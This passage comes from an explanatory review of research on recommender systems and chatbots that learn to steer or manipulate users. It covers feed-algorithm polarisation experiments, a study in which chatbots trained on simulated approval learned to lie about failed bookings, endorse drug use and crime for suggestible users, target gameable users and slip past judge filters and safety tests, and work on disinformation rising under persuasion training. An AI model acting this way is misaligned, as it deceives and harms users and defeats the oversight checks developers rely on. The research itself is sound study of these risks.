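More realistic simulated users would help decide between such assumptions, but they are still hard to build. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *PsyBer-Agent* that current simulators based on language models generate realistic short-term reactions but fail to capture fatigue, mood and shifting preferences. They propose calibrating simulated users against logs of real behaviour. Experiments on live platforms do not need simulated users, but *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*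 (2025) points out that they usually run for short periods and within limits that the platforms set.

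## What studies of real recommenders show

To show that a live recommender has learned to steer real people, someone would have to establish three links:

1. What the recommender shows changes its users.
2. The change raises the metric that the recommender trains on.
3. Training made that content more frequent for this reason.

Suppose a social network trains its feed to get replies, and angry political posts become more common in it. The feed may only have learned the tastes of people who were already angry. Or the posts may make readers angrier, and that anger may produce replies, to the same post or to others in later weeks. Only the second case can be learned steering, and only if training favoured the posts because of those replies.

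### Whether feeds change people's politics

Most field experiments test the first link. Many of them measure affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and about the other one.

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta on experiments with consenting Facebook and Instagram users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced some users' default feeds with reverse-chronological ones for three months. These users spent much less time on both platforms. Prithvi Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that, on Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds and exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.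 The researchers concluded that their findings "rule out even modest effects" (quoted in Reason's *Our News Feeds, Ourselves*, 2023).

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month experiment with 23,377 users. The treated group got 36.2% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, compared with 53.7% in the control group. This had no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each, where a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ.

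Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds had no detectable effect on polarisation either, and neither did removing political ads from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports the ad experiments, which involved 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users.

Results for YouTube are similar. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used a copy of YouTube's interface, with recommendations made more partisan for some of them. The more partisan recommendations had little effect on political attitudes. Participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, from Penn's Computational Social Science Lab. An earlier version of the work,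 *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), warns that academic experiments cannot feasibly detect very small effects.

### How much the null results rule out

These results are strong evidence that altering one person's feed for a few months does not greatly change their politics. They do not rule out smaller effects, and a larger set of changes to people's feeds has since produced one.

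Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. Participants got either the platforms' own rankings or one of five alternatives, which favoured, for example, posts likely to interest both parties or news from a range of credible outlets. Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues could not have ruled out an effect that small.

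The gap between people's feelings about the two parties fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year over the past few decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. In a ten-day experiment on X that Stray and colleagues cite, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues pushed polarising posts down the feed and found an effect of 2.1 points. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert cautioned that this experiment measured short-term effects in the most heated phase of the election.

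Cunningham, an economist who worked at Facebook and Twitter, estimates in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* that the 2020 feed changes shifted affective polarisation by less than 0.03 standard deviations. Nationally, it rose by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. But the experiments changed individual users' feeds only briefly, while their friends and family kept theirs. Cunningham's rough guess is that social media's total effect would be 10 or 20 times larger than such experiments can measure. An individual effect of 0.03 would then imply a total of 0.3 to 0.6, or roughly a quarter to a half of the rise. Cunningham doubts that social media caused most of the rise, because polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed and other countries do not show a similar increase.

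Facebook's default feed was also unusual in late 2020. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to it during the chronological-feed experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing the chronological feed with an algorithm that probably showed less news from untrustworthy sources than usual.

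### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The 2020 experiments took the algorithm away from people who were already using it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. The researchers could do this without the company's help because, in 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. They randomly assigned US users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who stayed on the same one.

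| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The differences in the first column are all statistically significant, and those in the second are not. Affective polarisation and party loyalty did not change significantly in either direction, which agrees with the Meta results.

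Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the effects of switching the algorithm on persist because people keep following the accounts they discover. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched it on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not. If Facebook's algorithm had already shaped whom people followed, removing it for three months would not have undone that influence.

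The 24% of participants who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may also have reacted differently from the rest for reasons the survey did not capture.

The experiment supports the first link for some political opinions on X in 2023. It can't show why the algorithm favoured conservative posts, because a chronological feed lacks both what X's engineers chose for the algorithm and what it learned in training.

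### Whether the change raises engagement

Researchers have less evidence about the second link. The closest is *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an audit of Twitter (now X) by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023). In February 2023 they asked 806 users about the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for them and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed.

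The algorithm's picks expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward political opponents (0.24) than the chronological tweets did. They also left readers feeling worse about their opponents (0.17). Users said they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones (0.18), even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm kept people on the platform longer.

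So the algorithm picked tweets that changed readers' feelings, at least briefly, and it increased the time they spent on Twitter. The audit does not show that the change in feelings caused the increase in time. Readers may have stayed for other tweets, or engaged with hostile ones for reasons unrelated to mood changes. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* that people are substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents. A system that predicts shares would pick such posts even if they did not change readers' feelings.

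Milli and colleagues expected the algorithm's tweets to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms use A/B tests to choose algorithms that bring users back. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. A/B tests for retention evidently do not screen out anger, though the audit cannot show whether they select for it.

If polarised users were worth more to a platform, making them less polarised should reduce engagement. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. These figures are hard to interpret because the new rankings changed which posts users saw as well as how polarised they were, but they suggest that a platform can sometimes reduce polarisation without reducing the time users spend on it.

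### Whether training favoured it for that reason

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) suggest how a feed could learn to provoke people. They compared the stated values of 715 US users of X with the values in their feeds. Posts from accounts the users followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted tended to oppose their own, with a correlation of −0.15, and the mismatch was larger for Democrats.

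Replies may be the cause. Democrats tended to reply to posts that clashed with their values, and X's code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with a post could therefore get more posts like it and argue with those too. Epstein and colleagues say this loop still needs a causal test, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

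Even if the loop exists, it isn't necessarily steering, because a feed that had only learned that a user has long liked arguing would also show her more arguments.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes an experiment with a similar loop, in which the activity of hundreds of people continually updated the rankings they saw. But the researchers designed those rankings, so the experiment cannot show what a commercial recommender has learned.

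Recommenders with longer horizons have more to gain from slow changes in users, and Google has tested some on YouTube. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Minmin Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a production system that used a version of the REINFORCE rule and credited recommendations with what users did over the following hours. *SlateQ* (Eugene Ie and colleagues, 2019) reports that a long-horizon recommender got more engagement than a myopic one on live traffic.

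The extra engagement could have come from changing people's tastes or from recommending videos that lead on to others, such as the first part of a series. Neither paper distinguishes between these explanations. A horizon of a few hours also gives the recommender almost no direct credit for changing someone's politics over months.

### Russell's claim and the case for user demand

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that algorithms designed to maximise clicks learn to make people more predictable by changing their preferences. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on.

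Critics of this account reply that recommenders mostly follow what users already want. Milli and colleagues note that people often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other websites. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content on Facebook, users engaged with a larger share of the like-minded content that remained, as one would expect if they wanted it. Milli and colleagues also reranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see, and this mainly removed tweets from the other political side.

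The strongest evidence for this reply is *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues. They had automated accounts watch the same videos as real users. Some accounts then kept copying the user, while others chose only from YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than those that kept copying users, and the difference was greatest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. When accounts with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting that history after about 30 videos.

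This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender, after changes the company made in 2019, was not pushing typical viewers toward partisan videos. But a bot has no opinions to change, so the method cannot test the first link. It also treats the real user's choices as a measure of what she wants, although earlier recommendations may have shaped them. Milli and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their chronological baseline. Gauthier and colleagues found lasting changes in whom people follow, which suggests that the problem is real.

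Another difficulty for Russell's claim is that something in training has to reward predictability. Twitter's 2023 algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement. Unit tests by Krueger and colleagues suggest that training on present accuracy alone seldom rewards making future data more predictable unless developers also select among models. The claim is therefore more plausible for recommenders with long horizons, or for companies that choose among models using long A/B tests. The field experiments measured attitudes and time spent, so they don't show whether users' clicks became easier to predict.

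### Telling the two accounts apart

Suppose a platform randomly assigns new users to either its ordinary feed or a chronological one for six months, then shows both groups the same varied set of posts for a week. If people from the ordinary feed now click more, or if their clicks are easier to predict, the feed has changed them in a way that benefits the platform. If the groups behave alike, any earlier difference in clicks probably came from differences in the posts they were shown.

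This would test the first two links. To check the third, the platform could run the cut-path test by training a second recommender on the same records and scoring it as if users still had their original tastes.

An easier sign to find would be recommendations that get fewer clicks now but lead to more later, like the right-wing articles that the simulated recommender showed to left-wing readers. Learning about a user or avoiding clickbait might also produce this pattern, so the platform would still have to check whether the later clicks came from changed tastes.

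Outside researchers can do part of this work by using browser extensions to rerank real feeds without the platforms' permission. But Stray and colleagues could not change what people saw in mobile apps, and Gauthier and colleagues had to rely on most participants to report whether they had stayed on their assigned feed. Platforms can also change their algorithms during an experiment without telling anyone.

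Working with a platform gives researchers better data but less independence. Nyhan and colleagues say Meta could not block publication of their results. Michael Wagner, the academic observer appointed by the 2020 project, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

Ravi Iyer and co-authors object in *What can we learn from the first studies* that the first 2020 studies did not test whether optimising for engagement rewards divisive content and so increases polarisation over the long term. Iyer worked at Facebook for more than four years on the company's effects on society.

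Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major changes to their algorithms, and they hope that laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act will let outsiders audit them. They also report that access to data is getting worse. X and Reddit have added restrictions, and the Facebook dataset used in the study has not been updated since 2022. Better records of what users saw and did would help researchers test the first two links. Testing the third would still require retraining the recommender with a different reward, which only the platforms can do at present.

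## Chatbots trained on simulated users' approval

Outside researchers can run the whole training loop for a chatbot. They download a small language model, prompt a second model to play the users, and train the first model on the second's ratings. Williams and colleagues did this in 2024 to find out what a well-behaved chatbot would learn from users' approval.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights that its developer, Meta, had already trained for safety.

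### The training loop

Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot held a batch of conversations. Each began from a different opening, one of about 128,000 that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for the experiment.
2. A second language model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and dropped the rest.
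4. An update made the chatbot's replies in the first group more likely and its replies in the second group less likely. The updated chatbot then started the next round.

The update used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method inspired by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory of gains and losses. Many methods of training chatbots require two answers to the same message and a judgement of which is better. Thumbs-up buttons don't produce such pairs, because each user rates only one reply, but KTO can learn from these single ratings. For each rated reply, it calculates the ratio of the reply's probability under the current model to its probability under a frozen reference copy. Training raises this ratio for liked replies and lowers it for disliked ones, with smaller adjustments once the ratio has changed a lot.

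Because the labels depend on rank, some replies get a thumbs-up in every round, even if every reply is responsible. In the first round, these might be the replies that discourage gambling a little more gently than the rest. Training on them would make the chatbot slightly gentler, and the gentlest replies in its next batch would then get a thumbs-up.

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Williams and colleagues got similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, with a simpler method that imitates the best conversations and ignores the worst.

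### Four settings

The researchers trained a separate chatbot for each of four kinds of conversation. The table shows how simulated users rated the original chatbot and each trained one. All the users in these runs were gameable.

| Setting | Replies per conversation | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking | 2 | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice on risky acts | 2 | 8.35 | 9.50 |
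| Politics | 1 | 6.76 | 9.62 |

Harmful behaviour increased in all four settings. In the advice setting, the researchers measured it by how often users went ahead with the risky act. In the others, they used a judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

Users in the therapy setting describe a temptation, such as gambling, theft or drinking. According to the rating model's instructions, these users want the chatbot to approve. One user is a pharmacist who wants to sell medication from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever, told her she was only borrowing against future winnings, and advised her on how to keep anyone from noticing.

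In the booking setting, the user asks the chatbot to book a table, ticket, hotel room or flight. The booking tool always fails, and only the chatbot sees the error. Users dislike errors, so a chatbot that reports one tends to get a low rating. The trained chatbot often said that the booking had gone through. At other times it questioned whether the user should go, or kept asking for details as though it had not yet tried to book.

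Williams and colleagues had instructed the chatbot not to give ticket details after an error. But they also told it in the same instructions that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one, so it did not have to learn this on its own.

In the advice setting, the user is undecided about a risky act, such as taking up smoking. GPT-4o-mini estimates how likely she is to go ahead, and the simulation uses that probability to draw her decision at random. If she goes ahead, she tells the chatbot that she enjoyed it, which can raise her rating of its next reply. In one conversation, a transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The trained chatbot said that one missed dose wouldn't make much difference. The patient skipped it, and the chatbot congratulated them.

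Training taught the chatbot to leave out the drawbacks of such acts. Ratings had little room to rise, though, because the chatbot already averaged 8.35 before training. It also already behaved badly in some of these conversations.

The simulated political users were liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right, and they asked questions that looked neutral but hinted at their views. The original chatbot already tended to agree with them, and the trained one agreed even with extreme opinions. When a user asked whether political change sometimes requires violence, the trained chatbot said yes and praised Stalin. Williams and colleagues found particularly problematic replies in only one of the four political groups. Many of the other questions were mild, such as whether schools should spend more time on handwriting.

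Some habits carried over to settings a chatbot had not trained in. The chatbot trained only on risky acts also falsely reported successful bookings, and its average rating in the booking setting was 7.68, versus 2.91 for the original. The therapy chatbot got 9.56 from political users, almost as high as the chatbot trained on politics. But political training barely raised ratings in the therapy setting, and booking training slightly lowered them.

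### How much of this is steering

Williams and colleagues did not run a cut-path test, which would have required training a comparison chatbot on users who stayed the same whatever it told them. But the design of each setting shows whether a chatbot could have raised its ratings by changing the user.

In the advice setting, training could turn the chatbot's influence on users into learned steering. The reply affects the user's decision, the decision leads to a good experience, and the experience raises the next rating. A comparison run would draw each user's decision independently of the reply. Nudging the user toward the risky act would then not raise the next rating, so learned steering probably accounts for much of the nudging in the original run.

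In the booking setting, the reward depends on the user falsely believing that the booking succeeded. A user who knew it had failed would have no reason to thank the chatbot for claiming otherwise.

The therapy and political conversations end after one reply. The rating model's instructions specify what the user wants before the chatbot writes anything, and the chatbot gets a high rating by giving the user that. Holding the user's state of mind fixed would change little, so these two results are mostly sycophancy. A real patient might relapse after such a reply, but simulated patients never do, so training could not reward the chatbot for causing a relapse.

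Williams and colleagues call all of these behaviours "feedback gaming". They avoid Everitt and colleagues' term, "tampering", because it suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the user, such as a change of values.

### Finding the gameable users

Many real people in therapy would rather hear a difficult truth than have a chatbot approve of a habit they know is harmful, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two groups of simulated users. Gameable users rated the chatbot highly when it approved of the harmful act, and the others rated it highly when it discouraged the act.

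The chatbot received notes about each user, much like the memory feature of commercial chatbots. The notes gave gameable users traits that implied gullibility or too much dependence on the chatbot, and gave other users traits that implied independence.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and behaved appropriately with the rest. The researchers illustrated this with two versions of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as receptive to feedback, the chatbot helped him look for the causes of his anger, but when they described him as suggestible, it told him his staff were weak and he should yell more often.

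The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users got an average rating of 6.50 from gameable users, up from 4.30 for the original chatbot. Its average rating from other users also rose, from 6.79 to 7.14. The chatbot trained only on gameable users got 8.61 from them but 1.42 from other users.

So the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users gained only about half as much with those users as the one trained on them alone. Yet a forum post about the study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, reports that the share of gameable users made almost no difference to how much harmful behaviour those users received. The post suggests that the number of gameable examples may matter more than their share. In a product that collects a million rated conversations, 2% would still be 20,000 examples.

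The notes may have revealed which users would welcome bad advice, since describing someone as gullible already hints at this. At reviewers' suggestion, Williams and colleagues tried four other ways for the chatbot to tell users apart. Half of the users in these runs were gameable.

| Difference between the groups | Result |
|---|---|
| Notes suggest a liking for red (gameable) or blue (others) | The chatbot learned harmful behaviour faster than with the "gullible" notes |
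| No notes, clearly different opening messages | It also learned faster than with the "gullible" notes |
| No notes, subtly different opening messages | It struggled with one reply per conversation and did better with two |
| No notes, identical opening messages | It learned harmful behaviour easily but often misjudged users |

When gameable users and other users sent identical opening messages, the chatbot could tell them apart only by their reactions to its first reply. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. Colours also worked as cues, which shows that a cue doesn't need to relate to gullibility. The researchers suggest that mentioning gullibility may even have slowed learning, by making the chatbot more careful with those users.

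These checks don't show that a chatbot could find a 2% minority from subtle cues, because half of the users were gameable. A chatbot that guesses wrong about a user risks a very low rating. Going by the average ratings above, a harmful reply raises the chatbot's expected rating only if the user is more than about 55% likely to be gameable. When half of all users are gameable, a weak hint is enough to pass that threshold. When only 2% are, the hint would have to be about 60 times as common among gameable users as among the others.

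A long record of past conversations might contain a hint that strong. Williams and colleagues also note that users could accidentally train a chatbot to behave harmfully only with people who share their profile. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only in response to a particular trigger.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed examples from public safety datasets into every round of training, hoping to keep the chatbot from trying harmful replies in the first place. This slightly reduced harm in some settings but was not very effective, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data.

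The second was to have a judge model remove harmful conversations before each update. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested four versions of the filter:

- The judge says whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful.
- The judge answers the same question with the help of a long list of principles.
- The judge rates the harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers remove any conversation that scores above 2.
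- The judge gives a yes-or-no answer, and the researchers use the harmful conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them.

Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and when the researchers combined versions, some of the benefits did not accumulate.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. When a user who wanted a film festival pass mentioned a worry about subtitles, the chatbot agreed that they could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without ever mentioning that the booking system had failed. Chatbots trained without a filter sometimes did this too, so the filter made an existing tactic more common by removing a competing one.

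A user would eventually find out about a false booking, but someone who decides not to go may never learn that the system was down. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the study, Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole. Each filter removes the behaviour it can detect, but the ratings still reward other behaviours, and those that survive may be harder to notice.

The filters failed for two reasons. One, in the booking and advice settings, was that the judge missed many of the subtler nudges, so they stayed in the training data. The judge missed them in the booking setting even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see errors and that hiding one was deceptive.

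In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot became harmful anyway. The remaining conversations were borderline ones that the judge had accepted. Among these, replies that leaned a little further toward approval presumably got higher ratings, and the chatbot may have extrapolated from that pattern to replies the judge would have rejected. If this explanation is right, removing every harmful example from a dataset isn't enough. The developer would also have to make sure that ratings don't consistently favour the slightly worse of two acceptable replies.

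An audience member asked Carroll whether a model could identify gameable users so that developers could leave their ratings out of training. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, because the trained chatbot's written reasoning sometimes named the traits that distinguished these users. Even if this worked, it would not help in the booking setting, where no user can see the error.

### Standard tests

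Developers normally run some public tests on a chatbot before releasing it. Williams and colleagues ran two tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. On all three, higher scores are worse.

| Chatbot | Sycophancy in quiz answers | Sycophancy in feedback on work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
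| Therapy, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on risky acts | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The quiz test measures how much a chatbot's accuracy changes when the user hints at what the answer is or isn't. The feedback test measures how much the chatbot's opinion of a poem, argument or maths solution depends on whether the user likes it or wrote it. The toxicity score is the chance that at least one of 25 attempts to complete a sentence is toxic.

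The therapy chatbot trained only on gameable users and the political chatbot both did worse than the original on the same two tests, so the tests detected some of the change. But they missed the false bookings completely, and the chatbot that targeted 2% of its users scored slightly better than the original. The test questions did not include the notes that triggered its harmful behaviour.

Mixing in safety data improved all three scores but did little to stop the therapy chatbot from encouraging harmful acts. A developer who relied on these tests would conclude that the safety data had worked.

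A commenter on the forum post suggested running such tests with each user's notes included. One of the researchers replied that this would be affordable and would probably catch some, though not all, of the harmful behaviour. It would resemble using the filters on live conversations, and those filters had also missed things. Outsiders would have trouble running this check because they don't have the users' notes or the training conversations.

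### The chatbot's written reasoning

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning in a private scratchpad before replying. Ten per cent of its users during training had been gameable. The chatbot had not used a scratchpad in training, so the ratings had never directly rewarded any particular way of reasoning.

One user is addicted to methamphetamine, has been clean for three days and is afraid of losing his job because he can't stay awake. When the notes describe him as dependent on the chatbot, the chatbot writes in the scratchpad that a therapist has a duty to make him feel worthy and hopeful, and that the drug is the key to doing so. It plans to leave out the drug's harms. When the notes describe him as open to other ways of managing stress, it plans to warn him about relapsing.

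The chatbot almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. To make such a justification as hard as possible, the researchers wrote notes saying that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully if he took the drug. In 20 attempts, the chatbot advised against the drug only once. In one of the others, it wrote that the doctors were wrong, and in another, it wrote that the user would die if he did not take the drug.

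Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning), after the human habit of finding good reasons for what one already wants to do. In rare cases, the chatbot openly wrote that its aim was to exploit the user's vulnerabilities.

Williams and colleagues are cautious about treating these passages as evidence that the chatbot planned to manipulate people, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produces its answer. They also instructed the chatbot to name a goal, explain why it had that goal, and then question the explanation. They call these instructions very extreme and say that milder ones produced only vague reasoning. A chatbot with no goals could still have written something that satisfied the instructions.

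The scratchpad also changed what the chatbot did. Without it, the booking chatbot typically invented the details of a successful booking. When it had a scratchpad, it stopped inventing details but still didn't mention the error. So the reasoning in the scratchpad can't be just a record of what happens when the chatbot replies without one.

A behavioural test like the one Ward and colleagues applied to GPT-4 would avoid this problem. The researchers could tell the chatbot that the user has already given it the top rating and can't change that rating. If the chatbot then stopped approving of harmful plans, that would be some evidence that it had intended to win the rating. If it kept approving of them, the approval might just be a habit left by training.

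### How far the results reach

No real person rated any of these replies. Williams and colleagues say that repeatedly releasing such chatbots to the public and collecting ratings would be very costly and might be unethical. They argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users rate replies the way the simulated ones did. Some may do so because they like having their views confirmed, and others because they give a thumbs-up before the harm becomes apparent.

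This is a good answer for the booking setting, where no user can see the error. It is weaker for the therapy setting, where it relies on the 2% result and so requires the chatbot to have strong clues about who is gameable. The simulated users also rated every reply and followed consistent instructions, while real users rate few replies and do so for mixed reasons. That would slow the learning, although a large company could average over far more ratings than the researchers had.

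Williams and colleagues also built the opportunities for this behaviour into the simulation. The booking tool never worked, and users who took risks always enjoyed them. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge from ordinary training on ratings. Measuring how often it happens would require tests in real products. A later section covers cases from deployed products, including OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o.

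The models were small, even for 2024. The researchers repeated the experiments on three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion weights, and harmful behaviour increased significantly in those models too. They spent less time tuning the training for these models, so they regard the results as a lower limit. A more capable model might be quicker to find replies that win approval, but it might also have had more thorough safety training.

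The later experiment by Zhang and colleagues partly agrees with these results. Its chatbot also learned to target certain users when it could read users' goals. When the goals were hidden, sycophancy spread to all users, a broader version of the mistakes that Williams and colleagues saw when their two groups began with identical messages.

Williams and colleagues tried crediting replies with ratings from up to ten turns of conversation, but training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two turns. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. That is plausible, since the simulated recommenders in earlier experiments shifted users' tastes further when they had longer horizons. But those users' tastes could drift over many steps, whereas most of the harm in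 these chatbot experiments came from replies that pleased the user immediately.

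## Training on sales, votes and evaluators' verdicts

The simulated users in the previous section rated replies meant for them alone. An advertiser or a political campaign usually writes one text for many readers and counts how many buy or vote. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what language models learn from counts like these.

Two models with about 8 billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. They were told to make the text appealing but faithful to the source. For each source, a model wrote two texts, and 20 simulated readers each chose one. GPT-4o-mini played all the readers, using short biographies that included one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

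### Learning from the winning text

El and Zou compared two training methods. One of them, rejection fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce the text that most readers preferred, together with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and discards the other text. This is close to the REINFORCE rule with a reward of 1 for a winning text and 0 for a losing one.

With text feedback, the simulated readers also write down what they think of both texts, and the model trains to predict these comments as well as to reproduce the winner. A comment can show which part of the winning text appealed to the reader, which the choice alone does not.

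The researchers tested the trained models on 1,024 new sources for each job. In the table, the win rate is how often readers preferred the trained model's text to the untrained model's, so 50% means no improvement. The other rows give the percentage of texts that GPT-4o flagged for each problem.

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, rejection | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, before | Llama, rejection | Llama, text feedback |
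|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales: win rate** | 50 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| **Elections: win rate** | 50 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 50 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populist language | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| **Social media: win rate** | 50 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 50 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
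| Disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

El and Zou report that misalignment increased in nine out of ten cases, where each case averages the two training methods for one model and problem. When the methods are counted separately, misalignment rose in 18 of 20 cases. The two exceptions were Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell under both methods.

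The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's posts, was a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The abstract also pairs some gains and harms from different runs. For example, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

A post counted as disinformation here only if GPT-4o found numbers in it that did not appear in the source, so a serious falsehood without new numbers would not count. In one example, the article said that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post said 80.

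El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Win rates rose again, but only 13 of the 20 harm figures increased. Misrepresentation and populist language increased in every run, while disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

The repeat also gives a rough idea of how much these figures vary by chance. GPT-4o flagged 7.78% of untrained Llama's posts for disinformation in the first experiment and 5.86% in the second, although the untrained model had learned nothing from either audience. That gap is almost as large as the drop after training. The rise in flagged posts from Qwen under text feedback is less likely to be due to chance, because the trained rate was 4.79% with both audiences and the untrained rates were 1.66% and 2.70%.

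### Whether the harms won the readers

The sales figures in "Moloch's Bargain" don't support the title's suggestion that the models won by giving up honesty. After training with text feedback, GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of Llama's pitches as misleading. Even if all of those pitches had won, they would account for only 1.3 points of the 5.9-point gain over an even split. Qwen's pitches became slightly more misleading but brought almost no gain. Populist language is common enough to explain the gains in the elections task, but El and Zou did not test whether it did.

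They also asked real people to choose between pitches by trained and untrained Llama. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. The paper's significance test overstates the certainty because it treats the 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would contain a misrepresentation, so people were probably responding to something else.

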